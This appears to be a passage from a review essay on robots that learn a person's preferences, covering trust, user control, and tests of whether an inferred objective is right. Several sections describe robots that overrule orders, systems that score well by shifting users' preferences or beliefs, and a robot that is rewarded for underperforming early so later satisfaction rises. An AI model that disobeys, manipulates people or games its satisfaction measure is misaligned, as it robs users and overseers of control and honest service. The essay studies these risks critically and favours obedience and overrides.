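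However, the simulation can't show that real people behave this way. The simulated people gained and lost trust exactly as the model prescribes, and the model defines success by the person's reward, so the link between alignment and trust was an assumption. The follow-up also reports an experiment with people, but it is not a replication, because the 24 participants and their results are the same as in the earlier work. All of them faced gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites, and with only one level of risk, the experiment can't show whether risk matters.

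In the simulations, even a perfectly aligned recommender can lose trust. Suppose the person and the recommender both have a health weight of 0.8, and the chance of a gunman is 0.4. Sending the armoured robot always costs 2. Going straight in costs 8 if there is a gunman, or 3.2 on average. By the person's own values, the recommender should advise sending the armoured robot every time. But 60 per cent of sites have no gunman, and at those sites the person counts the advice as a failure because the armoured robot wasted time. With failures counting double, trust would fall towards 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.2), or 0.25.

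The coffee arm has the same problem. Most mugs that pass over a laptop don't spill, so even an owner who wants the laptop protected may find the detour needlessly slow on nearly every delivery. Bhat proposes looking for a middle ground between fully adopting the person's values and ignoring them. That seems wrong here, because the robot would give worse advice in order to look better. Telling the person the odds would be more honest, and would let them judge the advice by what anyone could have known at the time.

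### Robots in the room

Studies with physical robots mostly concern other kinds of adaptation. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 29 people solve a mystery with Misty, a small mobile robot that talks. Participants first had to identify a suspect by asking the robot yes-or-no questions, then work out a location from technical logs that the robot couldn't read. A responsive version offered help and encouragement when it inferred that someone was hesitating or frustrated. A neutral version mostly just answered questions and checked in after long silences.

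In five sessions, speech recognition failed so often that no real conversation took place. Among the other 24 people, those with the responsive robot rated it 67 out of 100 on one trust scale and 77 on another, against 39 and 59 for the neutral robot. Their answers were 66 per cent correct on average, against 60 per cent with the neutral robot, not a significant difference. When Heron and Lau included all 29 people, the estimated advantage in trust shrank to about 7 points on each scale, and they could no longer rule out that the responsive robot had no advantage. Some volunteers had missed their sessions, and their replacements took the next free slot instead of being assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

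The extra trust had some basis, as the responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84 per cent of exchanges, compared with 68 per cent for the neutral one. But it also encouraged people in 36 per cent of exchanges, which the neutral robot never did, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the encouragement. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) goes further and concludes that people will trust an attentive robot even when it is wrong. If so, a robot arm that says something kind as it carries the mug over the keyboard might earn more trust than a silent one that carries it around the keyboard.

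Evidence on repeated use is scarcer still. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review, cites a longer study by Van Maris and colleagues in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. The review treats this as a possible sign of "embodied persuasion", the idea that a robot's physical presence may influence people. It could equally be calibration, with people gradually learning that the robot was reliable. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how well the robot performed. No one has yet repeated Bhat and Shi's comparison with a real arm that learns one owner's wishes over several weeks.

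### From alignment to better teamwork

The argument that adapting improves teamwork has four steps. Adapting brings the robot's objective closer to the person's, which makes the person trust the robot more. That trust leads the person to rely on the robot more, and this reliance improves the team's performance.

How much a robot gains by adapting to a person depends on how closely its initial objective matches theirs. Most students in Bhat and Shi's experiments cared more about the soldier's health than about time, so data from earlier students gave the robot a good prior. People's preferences about coffee and laptops may be about as uniform, but they probably differ more on how close a robot arm should come to their face, so adapting can help more there.

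The rise in trust from about 0.4 to 0.65 is the best evidence that bringing a robot's objective closer to a person's raises trust. But better alignment doesn't always raise trust. Yuan and colleagues' scouts learned more when they gave reasons, but people didn't trust them more. The displays in Belsare and colleagues' study improved the robot's guesses but had little effect on trust. Heron and Lau's robot gained trust without inferring anyone's reward function.

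People's reliance on a robot fails to match their trust in it even more often. People followed the evacuation robot after watching it fail, and Pusceddu and colleagues' participants did not follow the robot they thought more loyal. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), people corrected a highly competent robot at the first sign of trouble, perhaps because they expected more of it, but waited to correct an incompetent one until it was clearly about to fail. The researchers had expected people to leave the competent robot alone. This also matters for reward inference, because a robot that takes silence as approval will draw the wrong conclusion about what a patient owner wants.

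Relying on a robot improves results only when the robot does better than the person would have done alone. In the experiment with the uninformed prior, participants followed seven more recommendations per mission from the adapting recommender than from either of the others, but performance did not improve significantly.

Even perfectly calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good reliance. Suppose a robot arm would handle 80 of 100 deliveries well, and its owner, who never spills, takes over 20 of them. If the owner takes over exactly the 20 that would have gone wrong, all 100 go well. If they choose 20 at random, the arm handles on average 64 of the remaining 80 well, so 84 go well in total. In both cases the owner might rate their trust at 0.8, which matches the arm's reliability.

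Trust ratings are therefore the wrong target for a robot that adapts, although a very low rating is a useful warning that someone is about to give up on it. Encouragement or deliberate influence can also easily raise ratings for the wrong reasons. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), the robot trades off deliberate influence against trust. The sixth premise calls for measuring how often people accept the robot's good actions and how often they stop its bad ones. Bhat and Shi counted how often participants followed the advice but did not report separately how often they followed good advice and rejected bad advice. These figures would be fairly simple to add, because the threat level, advice, choice and outcome are known for every site.

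## User control and the robot's influence on the user

Suppose the arm has learned exactly how its owner likes coffee carried: slowly, low, and well away from the laptop. One day it moves the mug along the right route, but the owner wanted to fetch the coffee without its help. A reward function that scores only routes has no term for who moves the mug, so even a perfect estimate of the weights can leave people with less control than they want. The sixth premise of the argument requires that people stay in control.

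A robot may also change what its owner wants. Someone who watches a robot arm pass over a laptop's keyboard a hundred times without spilling anything may stop worrying about the laptop. The first premise requires an objective stable enough to infer, but a robot that can change that objective may be able to score well by doing so.

### How much control people want

Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling what happens. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Preserving Sense of Agency* by asking 21 people to imagine using four versions of the same household robot. Participants rated each version on six five-point questions about topics including control, predictability and responsibility. The table shows the average ratings estimated with the researchers' statistical model.

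| Robot | Who determines what it does | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Driven remotely by the user | The user, moment by moment | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | The robot, following the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The robot, as its manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| Driven remotely by a hired professional | The professional | 1.4 |

In this model, autonomy alone lowers the rating by about 0.9 points, and a third party's involvement alone lowers it by 2. Trust in the hired operator offsets much of that, since someone who fully trusted the operator would rate that robot 2.6.

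The second row is encouraging for reward inference. Participants read that this robot learns from their demonstrations and then follows their preferences, which is roughly the goal of reward inference. However, they also read that they could take over with a controller whenever they were dissatisfied, and that the fully autonomous robot might start chores nobody had asked for. Either of these differences could explain the one-point gap between the two robots as easily as the teaching could.

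Participants then ranked the robots for eight tasks, but the researchers left two out of the analysis because they had caused confusion. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly ranked the taught robot or the fully autonomous one first. For feeding a dog or playing board games with a sick mother, they most often wanted to drive the robot themselves, but they disagreed about the second choice. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose to drive the robot and ranked the fully autonomous one last. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was.

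So the same owner may want the arm to act alone with a glass of water but wait for orders with a pan of hot oil, in which case a single autonomy setting would be wrong for one of the tasks. But the evidence is limited, because all 21 participants were between 18 and 34, 18 were women, and none operated a robot. Some ranked the user-driven robot lower because they doubted they could control it well, and that doubt might grow or disappear after using a real one.

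### People who need the help

People who can't easily lift a mug have more to gain from an autonomous arm, so they might want more autonomy from it. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 24 wheelchair users at a rehabilitation trade fair in Düsseldorf. Participants used head movements, a joystick or large buttons to steer an arm that took boxes from a shelf and put them in a basket. At each point the system suggested a likely direction of movement, and the person chose whether to follow it. Everyone completed the task.

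When Goldau and colleagues asked participants how much automation they would like, on a ten-point scale from none to complete, the most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. They agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential, but they did not want to depend on a device. Several also asked for a way to steer manually when the suggestions were wrong. The participants had just spent an hour with a system that splits the work about evenly, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle. Still, people do not seem willing to hand over control entirely just because they need help.

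A good division of labour lets the robot work out how to move while the person decides whether it moves. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) built such a system and tested it for 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man who had been paralysed for 19 years. Sleeves on his forearms picked up the faint muscle signals he could still produce by trying to move his wrists, and he used these signals to drive a one-armed mobile robot.

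The user sent the robot to another room by naming the room and then holding the gesture for "forward". The robot planned the path but followed it only while he kept giving a driving command. If he turned left when the plan went right, the robot turned left, and a command to reverse cancelled the plan. This avoids the main danger of blended control, which is that the robot can move against the user's command when its confidence is high.

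Fetching an energy drink from the kitchen took the user 738 seconds in one trial without help and an average of 517 seconds in two trials where the robot helped with driving and lining up the arm, though he was also getting faster with practice. On another task, the robot mistook a cup for its lid, which contributed to a delay of more than a minute. He learned to describe objects more precisely. The study shows that a robot can help a great deal while its user still decides whether to move. Yang and colleagues measured usability and workload but not sense of agency, so the study doesn't show how much in control the user felt.

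### Feeling in control without giving commands

*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit control, in which the robot acts by itself but adjusts to things people do anyway, such as chewing, talking or leaning back. This is meant to spare people the tiring work of holding a gesture all the way to the kitchen or signalling for every bite of a meal. People may then feel in control without giving any commands.

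Gupta and colleagues reanalysed comments from users of two feeding robots:

- **WAFFLE** uses glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone to detect chewing and speech. The robot holds the next bite back while the person is busy and brings it forward when they seem ready. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two with them compared it with a robot that waited for an open mouth and one that ran on a timer.
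- **CRAFTT** watches the face, head and eyes for signs of discomfort, and adjusts how fast the spoon approaches and how far away it stops. Twenty-six people without impairments compared it with a version that never adjusted.

Among comments about control, 11 of 15 on WAFFLE and 13 of 15 on CRAFTT described feeling in control because the robot responded to the person. All 11 comments about workload said that it fell. These fractions exclude everyone who did not mention the subject, and a single researcher coded the comments for each robot, so they show that the feeling is common but are not a reliable estimate of how many users share it.

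A few people, however, preferred opening their mouths because it was a clear, deliberate signal, and some liked the version of CRAFTT that never adjusted because it was consistent. Others felt they had to keep unnaturally still so that WAFFLE, which was supposed to need no control from the user, would not misread them.

Gupta and colleagues interpret the sense of control as a person's perception that their behaviour meaningfully influences the robot. This perception is valuable, but a person can have it and still be unable to stop the spoon. One CRAFTT user commented, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions", but the system adjusted only its speed and stopping distance. Actual control means the robot would have acted differently if the person had wanted something different. Implicit control provides this only for wishes that affect the signals the robot measures. For example, someone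 who has finished chewing but feels sick looks ready to the robot for the next bite, and a person wincing at a sore back may slow the spoon without meaning to.

Feeling in control is therefore not enough for the sixth premise, and it may do harm if it stops people from looking for the off switch. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers can combine implicit control with an explicit safety override. The override should be compulsory in a robot that puts metal or hot food near someone's face, and the person has to be able to operate it with whatever movement they have.

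### When the robot should ask

A robot could also act alone most of the time and hand control to the user when a decision matters. Many systems ask for help when they are uncertain. In a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, Zhao (2026) reports that a robot's uncertainty only partially matches people's judgements of when they need to step in.

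*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives an example from simulated driving. When the car in front swerved, the human supervisor took over, but the learning system's uncertainty did not trigger a request for help. At another moment, its uncertainty triggered a request although the system was driving correctly.

One reason for the mismatch is that uncertainty does not measure how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the arm is evenly split between two routes, and choosing the wrong one would lose the owner 0.05 points of reward. Guessing loses 0.025 points on average. Now suppose the arm is 95 per cent sure that a visitor's hand will stay out of the way, and a scald would lose the owner 10 points. Carrying on loses 0.5 points on average, 20 times as much, yet a robot that asks only when it is unsure would ask about the routes but not about the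 hand. The robot can also be confidently wrong, as it was about the owner with the stiff joint. And sometimes the owner wants to pour the coffee, however sure the robot is.

Zhao proposes calibrating a robot's requests for help to people's own preferences about when to intervene. This looks feasible. In a study with a real robot in *MILE* (2025), people intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so always predicting "no intervention" would have been right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. A model that learned when people intervened was more accurate. But such a model also learns people's bad habits. If an owner tends to notice the visitor's hand too late, a robot that copies the owner's timing will also ask for help too late.

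### When the robot should disobey

If people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own wishes, a robot that knows those wishes could do better by ignoring some orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, work out when this is true. In their model, a person who knows θ gives an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. An obedient robot always follows. An inferring robot treats the orders as evidence about θ and does what its estimate recommends. The benefit of inferring is the autonomy advantage:

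autonomy advantage = average reward from what the robot does − average reward from what the person ordered

Suppose the owner orders the long or the short route every evening and cares only about clearance, so the long route is worth 1 and the short route 0. At β = 2, the owner orders the long route 88 per cent of the time and the short route by mistake the rest of the time. An obedient robot therefore averages 0.88 per delivery, while one that has learned θ averages 1, an advantage of 0.12. With a more erratic owner, at β = 0.5, the eventual advantage is 0.38, but the robot takes longer to learn θ because it learns less from each order.

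The robot can overrule its owner as early as the third evening. Suppose it starts with even odds that the owner cares about clearance or speed, and the first three orders at β = 2 are long, long and short. After the third order, the probability that the owner cares about clearance is still 0.88. The long route is then worth 0.88 on average and the short one 0.12, so the robot takes the long route despite the order.

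Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model is right, inferring what the person wants never does worse on average than obeying, because the robot can always choose to obey. They also prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders.

This argument fails if the robot's model of the owner is wrong. Suppose the owner never makes mistakes but orders the short route whenever the laptop is shut, which is one evening in five. The robot's model has no feature for whether the laptop is shut. The robot sees four long orders for every short one, concludes that the owner wants clearance and sometimes orders the short route by mistake, and always takes the long route. The obedient robot earns 1 per delivery and the inferring robot 0.8. Milli and colleagues call this loss "rebellion regret".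 The noisily rational model makes this loss likely because the robot can explain any order it doesn't understand as the person's mistake.

Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features is less obedient than it should be, while one with extra, irrelevant features is more obedient. This is a reason to give the robot many features, although Bobu and colleagues warned that a long list makes it harder to notice when the right feature is missing.

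The robot's prior can also make it disobey. If a robot starts with a 10 per cent probability that its owner cares about clearance, an order for the long route raises this to only 45 per cent, so the robot disobeys its first order. Milli and colleagues favour an estimate that ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the orders most likely. With a cap on the size of the weights, a robot using this estimate follows any first order that some set of weights would justify. A first order that no weights justify is a sign that the robot's features are incomplete and that it should obey. The estimate also leads to the same actions when the robot is wrong about β.

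These results come from proofs and simulations in which the robot can only obey or disobey. A real arm can ask "The short way tonight?", which would quickly resolve the case of the shut laptop. The reward in the model also depends only on what the robot does, so an owner loses nothing by being overruled as long as the coffee arrives by the better route. Many owners would still object to being overruled. On the third evening, overruling gains 0.76 points on average, and it is justified only if having the last word is worth less than that to the owner. The robot can't learn from orders alone how much people mind when it ignores them. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now, and the value people place on deciding strengthens the case for obedience.

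### Scoring well by changing the person

So far the owner's weights have stayed fixed while the robot learned them. Now suppose the robot's behaviour can change those weights. The robot makes two deliveries a day, and the owner at first cares only about clearance. The table is crowded, so even the long route has a clearance of only 0.4, with a speed of 0. The short route has a clearance of 0 and a speed of 1. If the robot takes the short route in the morning and nothing spills, the owner relaxes and by the afternoon cares only about speed.

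| | Long route twice | Short route twice |
|---|---|---|
| Morning delivery, by the owner's weights that morning | 0.4 | 0 |
| Afternoon delivery, by the owner's weights that afternoon | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total, by the weights at the time | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total, by the original weights | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total, by the changed weights | 0 | 2 |

A robot that maximises satisfaction at each moment takes the short route twice. It ignores the owner's wishes in the morning because this leads the owner to want speed, and an owner who wants speed is easier to please. It does this although nobody programmed it to persuade anyone. If it planned only one delivery ahead, it would take the long route, because that route scores 0.4 for satisfaction and the short route scores 0.

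*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general by extending the standard model of sequential decisions so that each action can change the person's reward parameters θ as well as the state of the world. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The system loses 100 points for the first one because Bob doesn't want it, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains 100 for each later one. Over three or more steps, the system scores best by always showing them.

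The seemingly obvious remedy, scoring everything by the person's original weights, can keep the person from learning something that might change those weights. In the table, the robot that does this takes the long route twice, as the owner first wanted, so the owner never finds out that the arm is steady enough for the short route. Carroll and colleagues call the general problem reward lock-in. In their example, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one.

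The two sets of weights in the table lead to different plans, and the mathematics doesn't determine which set should count. The weights would be the same whether the owner had learned something true about the arm or had become careless. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the right objective when preferences change. Each either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. Planning less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

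Most of the robots in this literature have no incentive to change their users, because they assume that θ is fixed and so never plan to alter it. They can still change users by accident, and would then treat the change as noise. The incentive appears when a developer trains a robot by trial and error on its users' ratings over weeks. Such training favours any behaviour that comes before high ratings, including behaviour that changes the person giving them. A household robot whose manufacturer tunes it on monthly satisfaction scores is much closer to this kind of training than a robot arm that learns four weights from a few pushes.

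### Whether to model the influence

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that since a robot can't avoid influencing people, it should do so knowingly. Their robot keeps track of two things. One is the state of the task, which it can observe. The other is the person's internal state, such as trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction, which it has to estimate from speech, facial expression or posture. It also predicts how each of its actions, including waiting, will change that internal state. Its reward has two parts:

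R = (task progress, satisfaction)

The designer has to decide how to balance task progress against the robot's relationship with its user. For example, a robot that detects that its user is losing trust might slow down for a while to repair the relationship.

Tsoi and colleagues claim that influence is more dangerous when the robot has no model of it. A robot needs an estimate of its owner's trust to obey a rule such as "never raise trust by more than this much in a day". They also admit that a robot able to change someone's state for the better can use the same mechanism to change it for the worse, which they call influential inseparability. As safeguards, they suggest limiting how fast a robot may change a person's trust and penalizing it for reducing the person's autonomy, but they have not yet built either.

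In the two-delivery example, the robot could ask before taking the short route only if it could predict that the route would change its owner's mind. But Tsoi and colleagues also include the person's satisfaction in the reward, which gives the robot an incentive to exploit such predictions. They note that people judge an outcome against what they expected, and prefer improving performance to declining performance even when the total is the same. A robot that maximises satisfaction defined this way has an incentive to perform badly at first. If satisfaction is performance minus expectation, a delivery worth 0.8 gives a satisfaction of 0 when the owner expected 0.8, but 0.3 when a week of poor service has lowered that expectation to 0.5.

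A robot can be designed to predict its influence on a person without being rewarded for it. It would be safer for the robot to use its model of the person's internal state only for limits and warnings, and not to maximise the person's satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' results imply that this would still leave open whether to score the task by the owner's initial weights or current weights.

The evidence for Tsoi and colleagues' proposal is preliminary. Students drove a four-legged robot around obstacles, either competently or incompetently as instructed, and observers who didn't know the instructions rated how competent the robot looked. The ratings followed the instructions fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.69. This shows that people can tell good driving from bad, but not that a robot can change what anyone values or estimate someone's satisfaction while it works.

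### A car that keeps drivers guessing

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, published in July 2026, comes closer to a working version. An automated car has to merge into a lane in front of the same human driver again and again. If the car always gives way, drivers learn this and stop letting it in. The controller therefore estimates the driver's belief about how readily the car will yield, and plans its movements partly to change that belief. It has three modes:

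- The transparent mode behaves predictably and signals that the car will yield.
- The influence mode keeps the driver unsure what the car will do, with a bias towards pushing in.
- The adaptive mode switches to influence when fewer than 60 per cent of the last five merges succeeded or when the driver seems to expect the car to yield, and later switches back.

Thirty people drove against each mode 20 times in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, then rated the car on seven-point scales. The table gives the median ratings.

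| | Transparent | Adaptive | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

With the transparent car, drivers pressed ahead more and more as they learned that it would give way. The adaptive car held drivers back about as well as pure influence did, and they trusted it more, which is the result the researchers emphasise. But drivers trusted it less than the car that didn't try to influence anyone, and found it harder to predict.

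The researchers also report that drivers yield because the car is unpredictable. They base this on a simulation in which a predictably assertive car did no better than the transparent one. That result follows largely from the design of the simulated driver, who turns aggressive whenever the car has been predictable for long enough. Their estimates of real drivers' beliefs are also hard to check, because the reference values come from an optimisation that makes the same assumptions as the controller about how beliefs and behaviour are linked.

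The car changed what drivers expected rather than what they wanted, and its own goal conflicted with theirs. This can be fair on a shared road, since a driver who never lets anyone merge has no special right to get their way. That justification doesn't apply to an assistant that serves one person. The study is still a warning for home robots, because it shows that a machine can steer someone's beliefs over repeated interactions and that people don't enjoy it. Drivers in the influence mode at least felt that something was wrong, but influence that flatters or reassures people would not make them suspicious in the same way.

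### Influence that looks like success

Personalisation means adjusting a robot's behaviour to a model of one individual, so reward inference is a form of it. *Responsible Personalisation* draws on earlier research and on debates among 16 experts to review the risks of personalisation, several of which concern influence and control.

The first risk is that people gradually lose the ability or the will to act for themselves, even without coercion. A robot that anticipates every need leaves its owner with fewer decisions to make and less practice at everyday tasks, and the owner may come to doubt that they could manage alone. The review cites a care-home resident who refused to sleep without a robotic seal. The usual measures of success will not detect this problem, because they count it as an improvement when the robot completes more tasks and the person makes less effort. The loss may become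 visible only when the robot breaks down or someone takes it away.

Under the review's definition, manipulation means exploiting how people think or feel to serve the aims of the system or its designer over what the person would want on reflection. Measures of a robot's success can encourage this. If a company optimises its robot for engagement or continued use, a rise in engagement may be the result of manipulation. For example, a rehabilitation robot might avoid the exercises a patient dislikes but needs, and the patient would rate it highly.

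A robot's model of a person can also cause the behavior that seems to confirm it. Suppose the arm infers that its owner prefers not to get up, and brings the coffee before they can. The owner stops going to the kitchen, and the robot counts this as further evidence. The preference looks stable and easy to infer, as the first premise requires, but only because the robot helped to produce it.

The review also covers privacy and dehumanisation. The way a robot adapts to its user can reveal private information to bystanders. For example, a visitor who sees a robotic arm cutting up its owner's food might guess that the owner is ill. Dehumanisation means treating a person only as a profile to optimise, which can happen even if the profile is accurate. The review notes that the case for dehumanisation as a risk is still mostly conceptual.

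According to the review, physical robots may make these problems worse because people often find them more persuasive than on-screen characters and because they can act on the room itself. For example, a robot arm can put coffee in front of its owner instead of just recommending it. Studies comparing robots with virtual characters have had mixed results, and some found no difference in trust.

The review first recommends asking whether a robot needs to personalise at all. It contrasts personalisation with customisation, in which the user chooses the settings. Customisation takes effort and suits confident users better than others, but the user decides what changes. An owner who only wants the laptop protected could use a switch marked "keep clear of electronics", which the arm cannot turn off by gradually changing the owner's mind.

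## Testing whether the inferred objective is right

An owner can check a switch marked "keep clear of electronics" by looking at it. Learned weights are harder to check, because the owner might understand the numbers without knowing whether they will like the routes the arm takes. Transparency shows people the robot's objective, but they also need to verify that acting on it would suit them. Sanneman and Shah value transparency because it helps people find gaps in what the robot has learned. But people may miss a gap by looking in the wrong place, so the fifth premise also requires a way to tell when the robot no longer needs correcting.

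### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose something like a driving test, a short set of questions that a person could put to any robot. They define alignment by behaviour. In a given environment, a robot is exactly aligned with a person if its behaviour is the best possible under the person's reward function, whatever situation it starts from. A looser version allows a small loss:

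best possible reward − reward the robot earns ≤ ε

The person's reward function determines both amounts, and ε (epsilon) is the loss the person will tolerate. At zero, alignment is exact.

Under this definition the robot's weights can differ from the person's, as long as they lead to the right behaviour. The test therefore doesn't have to find out exactly what the robot's weights are. Each question offers two routes, and the robot agrees with the person only if

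θ·(φ of the person's choice − φ of the other route) > 0

where θ is the robot's list of weights. Each question cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out the half that gives the wrong answer. If every set of weights left after several questions leads to behaviour the person would choose, a robot that passes is aligned. A tie doesn't count as agreement. A robot with all its weights at zero would be indifferent between all routes, so it could take the right one today and the wrong one tomorrow.

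Suppose a detour adds one unit of clearance from the laptop and some delay. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can set the weight on time to 1 and the weight on clearance to w. The detour is then worth w minus the delay. The person accepts a one-unit delay but refuses a three-unit delay, so their w is between 1 and 3. The table shows what the detour is worth to a person whose w is 2.5 and to a robot whose w is 1.5.

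| Delay | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.5, accepts | 0.5, accepts |
| 2 units | 0.5, accepts | −0.5, refuses |
| 3 units | −0.5, refuses | −1.5, refuses |

The robot passes a test made up of the first and third rows. If the penalty for a detour in this kitchen is always one unit or three, the robot is also exactly aligned. But if someone moves the table so that the penalty becomes two units, the robot goes straight past the laptop and the person loses 0.5. A short test is enough only if it covers the trade-offs the robot will face.

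The test does limit the damage. The robot and the person can disagree only about detours whose delay lies between their two weights, so the person loses less than two units of delay on any such choice. A third question, about a delay of two, would halve that limit, and this robot would answer it wrongly.

In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a small grid to reach a goal on an island. Two questions are enough to check the robot's objective, one about whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering and one about whether it prefers walking on land to walking in water. The proof that these questions are enough assumes that the robot and the person weigh the same features, and that the robot always takes the best action under some fixed reward function.

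Brown and colleagues prove that, without the assumption about how the robot acts, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. For example, a robot that chooses between a good and a bad route by coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the good one ten times in a row. More deliveries make this less likely but never impossible. The assumption is reasonable for an arm that plans its routes from explicit weights, but much less so for a robot that copies demonstrations and may have no consistent objective.

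A tester who controls the robot's surroundings can learn much more about its objective. Suppose the person scores a situation at 0.6, where 0 is the worst situation and 1 is the best. The robot can stay there or take a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst. If it stays when the chance of the best is 0.55 and gambles when the chance is 0.65, its own score for the situation is between those numbers. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can use two environments built this way to establish approximate alignment in every environment with the same situations and reward. However, the tester needs to know the robot's choice in every situation and the person's reward function. Nobody can build such an environment in a real kitchen, although a simulator might come close.

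### When neither side can write its reward down

Most owners can't state their weights, and many robots can't either. Brown and colleagues' method for this case builds the test from the person's comparisons:

1. The person compares pairs of routes, and the system estimates their weights from the answers.
2. The system removes repeated questions and those in which the two routes differ by less than ε under its estimate.
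3. It removes any question whose answer already follows from the others.
4. The robot answers the remaining questions and passes if it agrees with the person on all of them.

In a driving simulation with artificial people, the best tests classified every robot correctly. One of these tests needed only six of the 100 comparisons the artificial person had answered. Going beyond 50 comparisons improved accuracy very little.

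A test that requires full agreement can fail an aligned robot because of a person's mistakes. If a person answers each of six questions correctly 88 per cent of the time, they get all six right only about 46 per cent of the time, so a perfectly aligned robot would fail more often than it passed. Raising ε helps at first, because people make most of their mistakes when two routes are almost equally good, but it also makes the test easier for misaligned robots to pass. In a pilot with real answers, accuracy rose and then fell as ε increased, peaking at 72 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

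Even the 72 per cent figure is uncertain, because the researchers gave the answers themselves and counted a reward function as aligned if the route it produced looked reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, since a reward function can produce one sensible route and fail elsewhere. The method works well in simulation, but there is almost no evidence yet that an owner could use it.

The test can also fail to reveal a missing feature. Suppose the system measures height and speed but not distance from the laptop, and the person clearly prefers one of two routes that differ only in that distance. Both routes have the same measurements, so the comparison rules out no weights and the system removes it as trivial, even though it was the only question that could have exposed the missing feature. Brown and colleagues reply that robots can now detect when their features don't explain what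 a person does. That helps, but such detectors can miss a gap when two concerns overlap, as the coffee demonstrations near the laptop showed. A safer design would show the owner any strong preference that the features can't explain.

### Why similar weights can mislead

Researchers who simulate people know the true weights, so they often report how close the robot's estimate came. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows how little this can reveal about behaviour. In its example, a person cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Robot A has learned 0.4 and 0.6, and robot B 0.6 and 0.4.

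| | Cosine | Reward lost on the first journey | Reward lost on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Robot B | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The robots score equally well on the cosine measure. Yet B loses more than six times as much as A on the first journey and drives perfectly on the second, because behaviour often changes in jumps as the weights change. A robot may pass an obstacle on the same side for a wide range of weights, then switch to the other side when the weight on path length rises slightly.

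Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that unless the cosine is exactly 1, the lost reward has no upper limit in the worst case, and that good performance on one task does not guarantee good performance on another. A real arm's losses are limited because its reach and delays are limited, but the problem also arises outside contrived cases. In simulated navigation, driving and drink-serving tasks, the average correlation between the cosine and the reward earned was only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between rewards earned in different settings averaged 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. The correlations may be higher for a robot that has learned well, because the researchers drew the estimates at random and many were probably far from the truth.

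The cosine compares weights, so it measures what Sanneman calls feature alignment, whereas the reward earned depends on policy alignment, the match in behaviour. In the detour example, the person's weight of 2.5 is quite different from the robot's 1.5, but they behave identically when the penalty for a detour is one or three. Weights of 2.1 and 1.9 are much closer, but would still lead to different choices when the penalty is two, though the robot's mistake would reduce the person's reward by only 0.1. An owner whose kitchen never changes needs only policy alignment. Feature alignment matters more if the robot will work in places where nobody has tested it, but close weights don't guarantee matching behaviour there either. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing in several settings, perhaps those where the robot is most likely to fail.

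### A score instead of a pass

A developer who is still adjusting a reward function needs to know how far off it is, which a pass or fail doesn't show. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some behaviours, the reward function ranks the same ones, and the score is the agreement between the rankings:

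(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. This measure is a version of the Kendall's τ used to score the scouts, adjusted for ties, and can be calculated without knowing the true weights.

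One example is a self-driving car whose reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10 per cent risk of crashing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4, so the reward function prefers it to staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. These four options make six pairs, and the reward function agrees with most people on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

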